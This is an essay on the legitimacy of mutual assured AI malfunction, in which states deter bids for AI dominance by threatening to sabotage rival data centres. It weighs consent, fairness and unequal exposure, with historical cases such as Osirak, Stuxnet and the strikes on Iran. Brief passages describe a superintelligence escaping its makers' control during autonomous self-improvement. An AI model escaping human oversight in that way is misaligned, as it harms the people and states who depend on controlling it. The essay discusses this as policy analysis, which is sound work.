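# Whether Mutual Vulnerability Makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction Legitimate

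## The proposal and the argument for its legitimacy

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which is supposed to keep it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

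Most of the debate since then has been about whether such deterrence would work, which is a separate question from whether states would have any right to practise it. Sabotaging another country's laboratories and data centres is ordinarily wrong, and a single state that set out to police everyone else's AI would face the obvious objection that nobody had authorised it to do so. MAIM looks different because the vulnerability is mutual. Each leading state (in practice the United States and China, with the standing of others in dispute) can disable the others' projects but cannot stop them from disabling its own. If all of them know this and go on living with it, perhaps they have in some sense accepted it, and perhaps their acceptance makes the sabotage legitimate.

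### Why a rival would resort to sabotage

The proposal starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state whose rival is close to building it has two opposite things to fear.

One danger is that the rival succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, and might even escape the nuclear deterrent that now restrains it. They expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Each generation would build the next at machine speed, turning a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure other states. In their example, Russia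 would take no comfort from American assurances that the system was for peaceful use.

The other fear is that the rival loses control of the system it builds. A recursion leaves little room for human oversight, and a superintelligence that escaped its makers would endanger other countries as well. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that for China a runaway American system would be no better than an obedient one that gave Washington unrivalled dominance. A project that rivals believe could lead to either outcome is called a destabilizing AI project. Rivals would decide whether to sabotage it based on their own judgement of the risk, whatever its owner intends.

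Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on the facilities, and finally a wider conflict that reaches beyond AI. A state can use a small disruption to signal that its rival has crossed a line, and Delaney expects a state to begin there because it leaves time to negotiate before anything worse happens. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat to be clear enough that nobody has to carry it out, and they deny that they are advocating attacks.

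They also claim that states need not create MAIM, because it is already the default. Frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that a state cannot easily hide or bury, on fragile supply chains for chips, and on companies whose security Hendrycks and Khoja call "remarkably lax". Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a state in a race does not want to spend. States therefore need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation", without first negotiating a treaty.

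The three were less definite about the timing in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for a general readership that TIME published the same week. There they expect that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The difference in tense matters for any argument that states have accepted the regime, because they can hardly have accepted something they have yet to notice.

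### The nuclear model and where it stops

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack. This ability to retaliate, called a second strike, removes the reason for striking first, since the attacker would be destroyed too. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the first atomic bomb, wrote in 1953 of "two scorpions in a bottle". Kluth applies this image to the present contest between Washington and Beijing in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

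*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into a short formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy completely, V the value of winning, D the cost of suffering retaliation, and I the cost of acting at all. A first strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so it pays only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose retaliation would mean a loss of 100 and acting a loss of 1. If the chance of disarming the enemy, π, is 90%, striking first is worthwhile once the prize exceeds about 12, but if π is 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. When both sides have a secure second strike, π approaches zero and the threshold approaches infinity, so both wait.

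According to the same analysis, an AI race has no such restraint, because a state that wins control of an aligned general intelligence dominates the loser in every domain and leaves it nothing to retaliate with. The threat therefore has to take effect before the race ends. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* draws the same contrast between MAD, which centres on retaliation, and MAIM, which centres on preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and complain that critics keep judging MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

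This changes the moral position more than the strategic one. A state that retaliates is answering an attack, whereas a state that sabotages a data centre under MAIM is acting on a forecast of what a project would lead to, against a country that may have attacked nobody. The timing of the threat also matters, because preventive action against a threat that may arise later is much harder to justify than preemptive action against an imminent one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage preventive, while Hendrycks and Khoja mostly speak of preemption and imminent threats. On either description, the saboteur needs a justification that the nuclear retaliator does not, and an appeal to consent might provide it.

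### A prediction and a recommendation

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two claims in *Superintelligence Strategy*. "Descriptive MAIM" is the claim that states will behave this way, so no country will manage to build superintelligence alone. "Normative MAIM" is the claim that they should, because the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people of good will should help bring this about.

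Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, taking the United States as the leader for simplicity. The first is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone (about 70% likely, in Delaney's estimate). The second is that, given this expectation, China attacks American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that, given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 25%.

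Analysts disagree about the first premise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent adversary, while others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If either view is right, losing the race would not be fatal, and states would have less motive for sabotage. Fear might still motivate it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

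Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states spell out the ladder of responses, talk to one another about red lines, avoid hardening their facilities in ways that rivals would read as preparation for a breakout, and build up means of verification. Joint off-switches would be a more ambitious version of the same idea. The TIME article is blunter and directs its advice at the United States, which it says should make clear that any destabilizing project by a rival will provoke retaliation, and should expand its capacity for cyberattack and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. The article also describes MAIM as a way "to maintain strategic advantage", which is hard to reconcile with a standoff that treats all sides alike.

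Critics have mostly disputed that the recommendation would produce the stability it aims for. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a probable cause of human extinction, agrees that states will not let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. But it finds the proposed regime unlikely to hold, because states cannot monitor the red lines, may not be capable of the sabotage they threaten, and would have to decide under immense stakes and uncertainty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, rate the risk of war as high in a world where countries restrain each other by threats of sabotage.

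Even if the optimists are right in both disputes, and states will behave as MAIM predicts and the world is safer for it, it does not follow that the saboteur had a right to act. Predicting that rivals will attack a data centre does not justify the attack. The recommendation comes closer, since it at least says what ought to happen, but it rests on a comparison of outcomes, and a policy with the best expected outcome can still wrong the people on whom it is imposed. Delaney considers how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely humanity is to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the United States dominates. This comparison leaves out whether anyone is entitled to decide the matter for anyone else.

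### What legitimacy means here

Legitimacy here means the moral standing to impose a regime on others. One way to test for it is to ask whether a government whose project has just been disabled can fairly complain that it was wronged. If the regime is legitimate, the government has no such complaint, even if it is angry and has lost money.

People use the word for several neighbouring things, and each of them can come apart from moral standing.

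Legitimacy is different from legality. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization from the UN Security Council, and an independent commission of experts later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. That judgment is coherent even if one disagrees with it.

Stability does not establish legitimacy either. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe for some four decades, through several revolts, but that did not give it the right to do so. The same distinction applies to Delaney's third premise about MAIM, headed "The US will acquiesce". The main reason offered is that Washington would want to avoid a third world war, so the prediction could come true if the US gave way without agreeing.

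The third is a widespread belief that something is legitimate. It is the easiest to confuse with legitimacy itself, because sociologists since Max Weber have used "legitimacy" as a name for the belief. Many subjects of Louis XIV thought that God had appointed him to rule. Their belief helped him rule, but it did not show that God had appointed him. Hendrycks and Khoja predict a change in this kind of belief when they write that norms will adapt to strategic realities. They argue that as security experts come to see the danger, opinion will grow more tolerant of sabotage, and governments will find it easy to justify at home and abroad. They may well be right, but public acceptance of sabotage would not show that the sabotaged state has no valid complaint.

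Barnett and Scher's comparison of scenarios is one of the few places in this debate where the word "legitimacy" appears. They list "international legitimacy" among the advantages of an internationally coordinated halt to AI development, but not among those of mutual sabotage, which are slower AI development and the limited cooperation required. They presumably mean the standing that comes from many governments signing an agreement. MAIM needs no agreement, which suggests looking for its legitimacy in something else that could give it that standing.

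### The consent argument

The argument that tries to supply it has five steps.

1. Each leading state can disable the others' destabilizing AI projects.
2. All of the leading states know this.
3. Each of them carries on without objecting to the situation or trying to escape it.
4. So each has agreed to be sabotaged if it bids for dominance.
5. Sabotage to which a state has agreed in advance is legitimate.

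This argument is a reconstruction, and neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor their critics make it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that states need only recognize their strategic situation, but recognizing it takes them only as far as step 2. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a moral objection, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats are self-defence against a bid for total power. The rest of their case is about stability.

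The argument is still worth setting out because the word "mutual" suggests it, and because it would give defenders of MAIM support that the original case for the proposal does not. A state that pleads self-defence has to show that the threat was grave and near enough, which is difficult when the threat is a training run and the evidence comes from spies. An argument from stability depends on correctly predicting how several nervous governments will behave. Prior agreement would lighten both burdens. A boxer who lands a punch need not prove that his opponent was dangerous, because both men agreed to fight.

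The first three steps are factual claims about capabilities, knowledge and conduct, which evidence could in principle settle. The fifth is a moral principle that most people accept in some form, provided that the agreement was free and informed. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which moves from a description of how states behave to a claim about what they have committed to, without identifying any act by which they made that commitment.

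The consent in step 4 could be tacit or presumed. Tacit consent is real consent that someone gives by conduct or silence where everybody understands conduct or silence to express it, as when a chair asks for objections, hears none, and the motion passes. Presumed consent is consent that others ascribe to a person because of that person's situation, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would surely have said yes. The argument needs tacit consent. If the consent were presumed, step 4 would mean only that a sensible state *would* agree to the regime, which is a reason to favor the regime but leaves open whether any state has agreed to it.

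It is unclear what the states are supposed to have agreed to. Under step 4, they accept sabotage if they bid for dominance, but under MAIM their rivals decide what counts as such a bid. Delaney lists the absence of clear red lines among the reasons the regime might fail, and notes that even the best candidate, recursive self-improvement, is a matter of degree. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line, and that precise lines are unnecessary because ambiguity can deter: an adversary that does not know where the limit lies keeps well back from it. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a deterrent, but it does little to show that states have consented to it. The vaguer the threat, the less a state can have agreed to by staying silent.

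A written agreement would avoid this problem because nobody would have to infer a signatory's consent from its silence, and at least one draft exists. Article 12 of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for "Protective Actions" against states that develop superintelligence. According to the accompanying notes, a treaty could leave such actions implicit, as similar agreements often do, but the draft states them explicitly, partly to describe when they are acceptable and to make them harder to misuse.

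### Two arguments that resemble it

"Everyone is exposed and everyone lives with it" can also be shorthand for two other thoughts, neither of which depends on consent.

One argument is that a permission open to all is fair. If the households on a shared driveway follow a rule that any of them may tow a car that blocks it, a newcomer who never agreed to the rule can still see that it gives her the same power over her neighbours as they have over her. That may be enough to answer her complaint when her own car is towed. On this argument, MAIM is fair because no state claims a right to sabotage that it denies to the others. A state that stopped other countries' projects while shielding its own would fail that test.

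The other is that a useful practice can bind those who benefit from it. On this view, a state that has been safer for years because its rivals held back from bids for dominance owes them the same restraint and cannot object when they enforce it. The benefit creates this obligation even if the state never consented to the practice.

The three arguments lead to different conclusions about a leading state that announces that it rejects MAIM and will answer any attack on its data centres with force. Such a case is plausible, since Delaney lists a credible American commitment to severe retaliation among the policies open to those who would rather see the United States race. The consent argument gives this state's rivals no licence to attack, because the only evidence that the state had agreed was its silence, which it has now broken. The argument from an open permission is unaffected, because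 the state remains as free as any other to use the permission it denounces. The argument from benefit depends on whether the state continues to profit from its rivals' restraint while refusing to show any itself.

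## Whether the leading states are equally exposed

The consent argument starts from the claim that each leading state can disable the others' destabilizing AI projects. That would make the states mutually vulnerable, but it wouldn't mean they are all in the same position. Their positions could be alike in four respects, and under a given regime they may be alike in some but not others.

Suppose local custom lets either of two farms on a river dam it. The farms have equal permission but unequal capacity, because a dam at the downstream farm doesn't reduce the upstream farm's water. Even if the downstream farmer found another way to cut off her neighbour's supply, the farms would differ in exposure if one had a deep well and hardly needed the river. They would differ in knowledge if only one farmer could see what the other was building.

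Under MAIM, states have equal permission if any of them may sabotage a bid for dominance, and equal capacity if any of them is able to. They have equal exposure if each would lose as much from sabotage as the others, and equal knowledge if each can see the others' projects. The proposal creates equal permission just by stating a rule without exceptions, but the other three kinds of equality depend on facts about particular countries.

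Russia may be able to sabotage its rivals' AI projects without being exposed to the same threat. Hendrycks and Khoja name it as a country with a weak AI programme that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete. But a threat to sabotage Russian AI in return would do little to deter it, because there is not much to sabotage. Many smaller countries have no AI project to lose and no means of stopping anyone else's.

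### Why any frontier project might be stopped

The main argument for shared exposure is that frontier AI has the same requirements whoever builds it. American and Chinese projects both need huge data centres and depend on fragile chip supplies, the vulnerabilities Hendrycks and Khoja point to. They think a powerful state could cut off the best chips for months or years. Delaney likewise notes that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, predict that this kind of concentration will make the new AI megacampuses high-value strategic targets.

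On the capacity to attack, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low. They add that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. The prospect of a ruined project is also a deterrent whether or not the victim would know who ruined it.

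On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. The strikes took down two of the three clusters of data centres in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. This suggests that a country far behind in AI can put some of a leader's data centres out of action, which supports the claim that such buildings are hard to protect. But these were commercial facilities close to Iran, so the strikes are little evidence about whether anyone could stop a guarded project in the American interior.

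### The credibility objection

Critics at RAND, the American research institute, doubt that either side could carry out the threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he had earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify an attack, since there is no obvious threshold for launching one.

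Mazarr seems to have in mind a country's whole AI industry, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have in mind mostly one kind of project, a huge number of AI systems engineering their own successors, which might occupy only a few sites. The small number of sites helps their case less if the project could easily resume elsewhere, because disabling one site would then achieve little. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres or move training to other facilities, and that progress in algorithms increasingly needs no central location.

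The threat a state poses depends on its willingness to attempt sabotage as well as its ability to succeed. A state that would try one time in three and succeed in 90% of its attempts poses the same overall threat as one that always tries and succeeds 30% of the time. Wildeford and Delaney think fear of the response could deter a saboteur. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear strike.

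If Mazarr is right about both countries, they are equally safe from sabotage, and Step 1 of the consent argument would be false despite this symmetry. Neither side of the dispute has much evidence. Nobody is known to have tried to stop a frontier project in a nuclear-armed country, and in the Iranian precedent that Hendrycks and Khoja offer, a much stronger state acted against a weaker one.

### The United States and China

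Most assessments put the United States ahead. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind. NIPP, an American defence think tank that is sceptical of arms control for AI, holds that China knows it is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built) and in the hardware to run advanced AI. The shortage of hardware matters even if China steals the best American models because, as Delaney observes, a state with less computing power may not be competitive with the same models.

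The United States and China can each damage the other's supply of chips, but China would have to risk a war to do it, while the United States can do it by changing a regulation. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and China could cut off that supply with a blockade or an invasion. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. The United States can slow China's AI projects through export controls, as it has done in varying degrees since 2022.

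A similar gap appears higher up the escalation ladder. Delaney notes that China seemingly cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. China therefore has a strong reason not to attempt a conventional strike on an American data centre, because it could look like the start of a nuclear war. If American forces can strike in ways that are plainly conventional, such an attack is less dangerous for them. The two countries' declared policies on retaliation also differ, since China says it will never use nuclear weapons first.

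China may know more about American AI projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones. Delaney expects that American security will be too weak to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American projects, and Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. But China could follow these projects closely and still fail to recognize when, by MAIM's logic, it should act. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

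These gaps can change, and an AI lead could widen several of them at once. In their summary of the case for MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney list better cyber offence and defence among the first benefits for a state that reaches superintelligence before others. That state would become better at sabotaging others and harder to sabotage. Mazarr concludes that a side that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked can prevent the other from attacking at all. Capacities that are roughly equal today could therefore become unequal during the bid for superintelligence that the regime is supposed to stop.

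### What the same delay does to each side

Even equally effective sabotage would affect the two countries differently. Suppose the United States leads by six months and either side can delay the other by six months, the minimum Delaney counts as successful sabotage. Chinese sabotage would erase the American lead, while American sabotage would extend it to a year.

This makes it harder to describe all sabotage under MAIM as keeping a balance of power. That description fits a follower trying not to be dominated, but a leader can use the same permission to sabotage rivals to stay ahead, and may have more reason to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a state trying to win the race has a motive to slow its competitors as well as to speed itself up. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash,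 2025) considers three ways such pressures could lead to war. It concludes that war is unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across the board) than to prevent one.

Followers are not necessarily acting for the common good either. NIPP suspects that China's interest lies in slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. A leader may also have a sound reason to stop a follower whose project is so careless that it might escape control. But that reason depends on the danger of the project, and would be just as good if the follower could not strike back.

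### How much inequality is too much

The same rule can constrain states unequally if they differ in their capacity for sabotage. Suppose state A can disable B's project with probability 0.9, and B can disable A's with probability 0.3. A bid for dominance by A then survives 70% of the time, and a bid by B only 10%. Both states are permitted to sabotage and prohibited from bidding for dominance, but A's bid is seven times as likely to survive.

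The difference in what deters them is larger still. Let V be what a state gains from a successful bid, C what it loses from a failed one, and p the probability that its rival disables the project. Bidding is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)V is greater than pC, which means that the prize has to exceed the loss by a factor of more than

V/C = p / (1 − p).

For B, p is 0.9, so the prize must be more than nine times the loss. For A, p is 0.3, and a prize of about 0.43 times the loss is enough. Whenever the prize lies between those two figures, the regime restrains B and leaves A with a reason to go ahead. Other pairs of probabilities give different results:

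| Chance that A's project is disabled | Chance that B's project is disabled | A bids if V/C exceeds | B bids if V/C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Suppose the prize is worth twice the loss. In the first two rows both states hold back, although in the second A is distinctly safer than B. In the third only B holds back, and in the last neither does, even though they are equally exposed. So no fixed ratio of capabilities turns mutual vulnerability into one-sided enforcement. Each state holds back only if it is exposed enough, given what it stands to win, and the regime can tolerate a good deal of inequality as long as both states stay above that level. The larger the prize, the closer to certain sabotage has to be before it restrains anyone, which is awkward for defenders of MAIM because they believe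 the prize is enormous.

Nobody can yet say which row describes the United States and China. Delaney's estimates approximate one of the two numbers. Delaney gives 70% for China's fear of disempowerment and 60% for its response, which multiply to a 42% chance that China delays American development by at least six months. This is a personal estimate, and a six-month delay may fall well short of disabling a project. Delaney says similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed, but gives no figure for an American attack on China.

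Both states can also have reason to sabotage each other even if one is more exposed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If disabling a rival's project gains a state 100 points and each attempt loses it 1, an attempt is worthwhile whether its chance of success is 90% or 30%. Two states with those different chances would both attack, and the less capable saboteur would usually lose its project.

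A defender could reply that B has no grounds for complaint, however unequal the odds. A burglar cannot object that the police catch him more often than a more skilful burglar, because he should not have been burgling. This is a good answer if bids for dominance are wrong whether or not anyone has agreed to forgo them. But then the wrongness of the bid justifies the sabotage, and mutual vulnerability adds little. The consent argument was supposed to work without assuming that such bids are wrong. The comparison also leaves out that under MAIM the enforcer is a rival in the same race, which gains each time it sabotages B.

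### Exposure that a state can end

Step 1 describes a condition that states can change. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States do so. The country would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to restrict its pace. It is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mueller was also one of Mazarr's co-authors on the earlier RAND critique of MAIM.

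Mazarr is more specific about the means, which include concealing, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, actively defending it, and building in redundancy. He wants to make sure that nobody can launch a preemptive strike against American AI. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also calls for geographic dispersion, but for reasons related to war in general, not MAIM in particular.

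Dispersion can greatly reduce a state's exposure. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any one site, attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently, and a project can continue at any site that survives. The attacker then has a 90% chance of stopping a project with one site, but only a 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, chance of stopping one with eleven, because it has to disable all of them. A state could move from B's position in the example almost to A's without strengthening any of its sites. This calculation gives the most that dispersion could achieve, because real attacks would not be independent (a single flaw in shared software could affect every site) and a large training run cannot always continue on a fraction of its hardware.

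RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* finds that developers could build such facilities today with proven technology. Inference means running a finished model rather than training a new one. The design depends on limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would seriously hinder a project that keeps rebuilding its own models. For now, it is probably easier to protect the use of a powerful system than its development, so development, MAIM's main target, stays exposed for longer.

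Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that protection is too slow and expensive for a state in a race. Delaney agrees that it would be slow and expensive, and thinks that China might close the gap in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect the exposure to last for some years. But it lasts only while states judge the delay and expense too great, and a state with a long lead can accept them more easily.

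Enforcement risks becoming one-sided when a state protects its own AI projects from sabotage and keeps threatening its rival's. Protection alone does not have this effect. Mazarr pairs resilience with a pledge not to attack the other side's AI, and a protected state that leaves others alone enforces nothing. Wildeford and Delaney describe an option that could lead to one-sided enforcement, in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress, and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. If the United States did all this and still claimed a right to sabotage Chinese projects, China would formally have the same right but could hardly use it.

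Some defenders of MAIM recognize this problem and want states to stay vulnerable on purpose. One argues in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article that states which prefer the stability of a mutual threat might keep their computing power centralized even when they no longer need to, and accept measures that make it visible to others. Step 1 would then have a firmer basis than current engineering and budgets. But each government would have to leave its most valuable projects open to attack and trust that its rivals were doing the same.

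## What symmetry adds to a right of preventive sabotage

If the leading states remained vulnerable to one another, a defender of MAIM could argue from fairness rather than consent. On this view, a permission to sabotage is easier to defend when every leading state holds it than when only one does, just as a permission to tow cars from a shared driveway is easier to defend when every household has it.

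### The case for a shared permission

When every state has the same right to preventive sabotage, none claims a privilege. If the United States may disable a Chinese AI project that threatens to dominate it, China may do the same to an American one, and neither has to accept that its security counts for less than the other's.

Symmetry also gives governments a reason to set a strict standard for sabotage, because any ground a government claims for itself is also available to its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion would clearly warrant disruption, and observe that most frontier AI companies are planning for one. The two they quote, Anthropic and OpenAI, are American. An American president who adopted their standard would therefore be telling China when it may attack American companies, and would have good reason to define a recursion narrowly and demand solid evidence of one.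 A state that could sabotage others while protecting itself would have less reason to be strict.

Reciprocity also weakens a state's motive to invent a pretext for sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows a state's own project along with its adversary's. A state gains less from holding back its rival's project if it has to hold back its own too.

The rest of the case concerns domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit counts people as dominated if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. His first remedy is to give the parties enough power to defend themselves against each other, and his second is to set up an authority that keeps them all in check. Pettit prefers the second, but no such authority governs the United States and China, so only the first is available to them.

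In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that approximate equality is one of the facts about human beings that explain why every legal system has rules against violence. People differ in strength and cunning, but nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest man has to sleep. Everyone therefore has something to fear from everyone else, which makes a system of mutual forbearance necessary.

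Hart argued that even the strongest person must sleep, and that this vulnerability gives the strong a reason to accept rules. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might never be vulnerable in this way. A defender of MAIM can therefore say that sabotage preserves that reason for powerful states. This is the best argument for symmetry, because an enforcer that no one else could threaten would destroy the equality it claimed to protect.

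However, Hart's argument gives MAIM less support than this suggests. Approximate equality makes it necessary for people to forbear, first of all from attacking each other. A rule that lets each party attack on its own suspicion resembles the situation that forbearance is supposed to end. Hart also doubted that the point applied to states, because he thought they were too unequal in strength for anyone to be sure that the law-abiding ones could overpower the rest.

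Symmetry does not favour a shared permission over a shared prohibition either. The mutual pledge of restraint that Mazarr proposes treats the United States and China as evenly as MAIM does. If all the tenants in a building may open each other's letters, none of them has a privilege, but each can still object when a neighbour opens hers. The towing rule seems fair partly because it is even-handed and partly because people who block a shared driveway are in the wrong. An even-handed permission to sabotage removes the objection that the saboteur has claimed a special right, but whether it removes any other objection depends on what the permission allows.

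### Enforcement by one side

Several times, a state has stopped another's weapons programme when the other state could not reach its own. Other governments' responses give some idea of how much of the objection to preventive sabotage is about one-sidedness.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin called the raid self-defence and promised that Israel would stop any enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter, and Margaret Thatcher called it a grave breach of international law. The Council also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards, as Iraq had already done. The double standard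 was part of the complaint, but the Council condemned the attack in its own right.

Stuxnet drew a much quieter response. The malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Russia's envoy to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said it could have caused another Chernobyl and asked the alliance to investigate, but the Security Council never condemned it. This near-silence is hard to interpret, because governments may have minded covert sabotage less than bombing, or they may have been reluctant to condemn an act that nobody admitted and some of them hoped to imitate.

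The latest case began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. American forces bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, the United States Mission to the United Nations (2025) told the Security Council that the United States had exercised a right of collective self-defence and advanced its "vital" interests in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme. Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a resolution demanding an immediate ceasefire, according to RTÉ's *Bombing of Iran marks 'perilous turn', Guterres tells UN Security Council* (2025).

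The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran says regime change was among their aims this time. Iran fired on American bases and Gulf states. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that a ceasefire followed in April, then a memorandum in June that soon unravelled, and a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz. In early December the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

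Hendrycks and Khoja, writing between the two rounds of strikes on Iran, used this conflict as their analogy for MAIM. In both cases a state acts before its rival has the capability it fears, but the analogy does not fit the mutual part of MAIM. Iran can hurt American forces and the countries that host them, but it cannot destroy the American nuclear arsenal, and Washington has never suggested that Iran would be entitled to try. Any justification for the strikes must therefore rest on something other than symmetry.

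The objections delegates raised on 28 February also show how little symmetry would settle. They appear in the United Nations meeting summary *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. The Arab League's observer complained that Israel attacked Iran to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons while itself refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accept safeguards. A regime that exposed both sides to sabotage would answer this complaint. But defenders of the strikes have another answer, which is that Iran, unlike Israel, had signed the treaty and promised not to build such weapons.

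The other objections were of a different kind. Iran denied that it posed an imminent threat. Russia said that international inspectors had never found signs of weapons development, and recalled the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. China and Pakistan protested that the attack had interrupted negotiations. If a rival disabled a government's data centre under MAIM, that government could make any of these complaints, and its own freedom to attack the rival's data centres would not answer them.

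Some of the states that kept quiet were not persuaded. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that most of the Council's fifteen members stopped short of condemning the United States and Israel outright. In 1981, the Council's condemnation was unanimous. Opinion may have grown more tolerant of prevention since then, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to for AI. But the change may also reflect the United States' role, since it was judging an ally's raid in 1981 and was one of the attackers in 2026, with a veto and many allies who depended on it.

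### Whether sabotage is self-defence

The dispute over MAIM's morality has so far been short. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence. They argue that a state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response to that pursuit.

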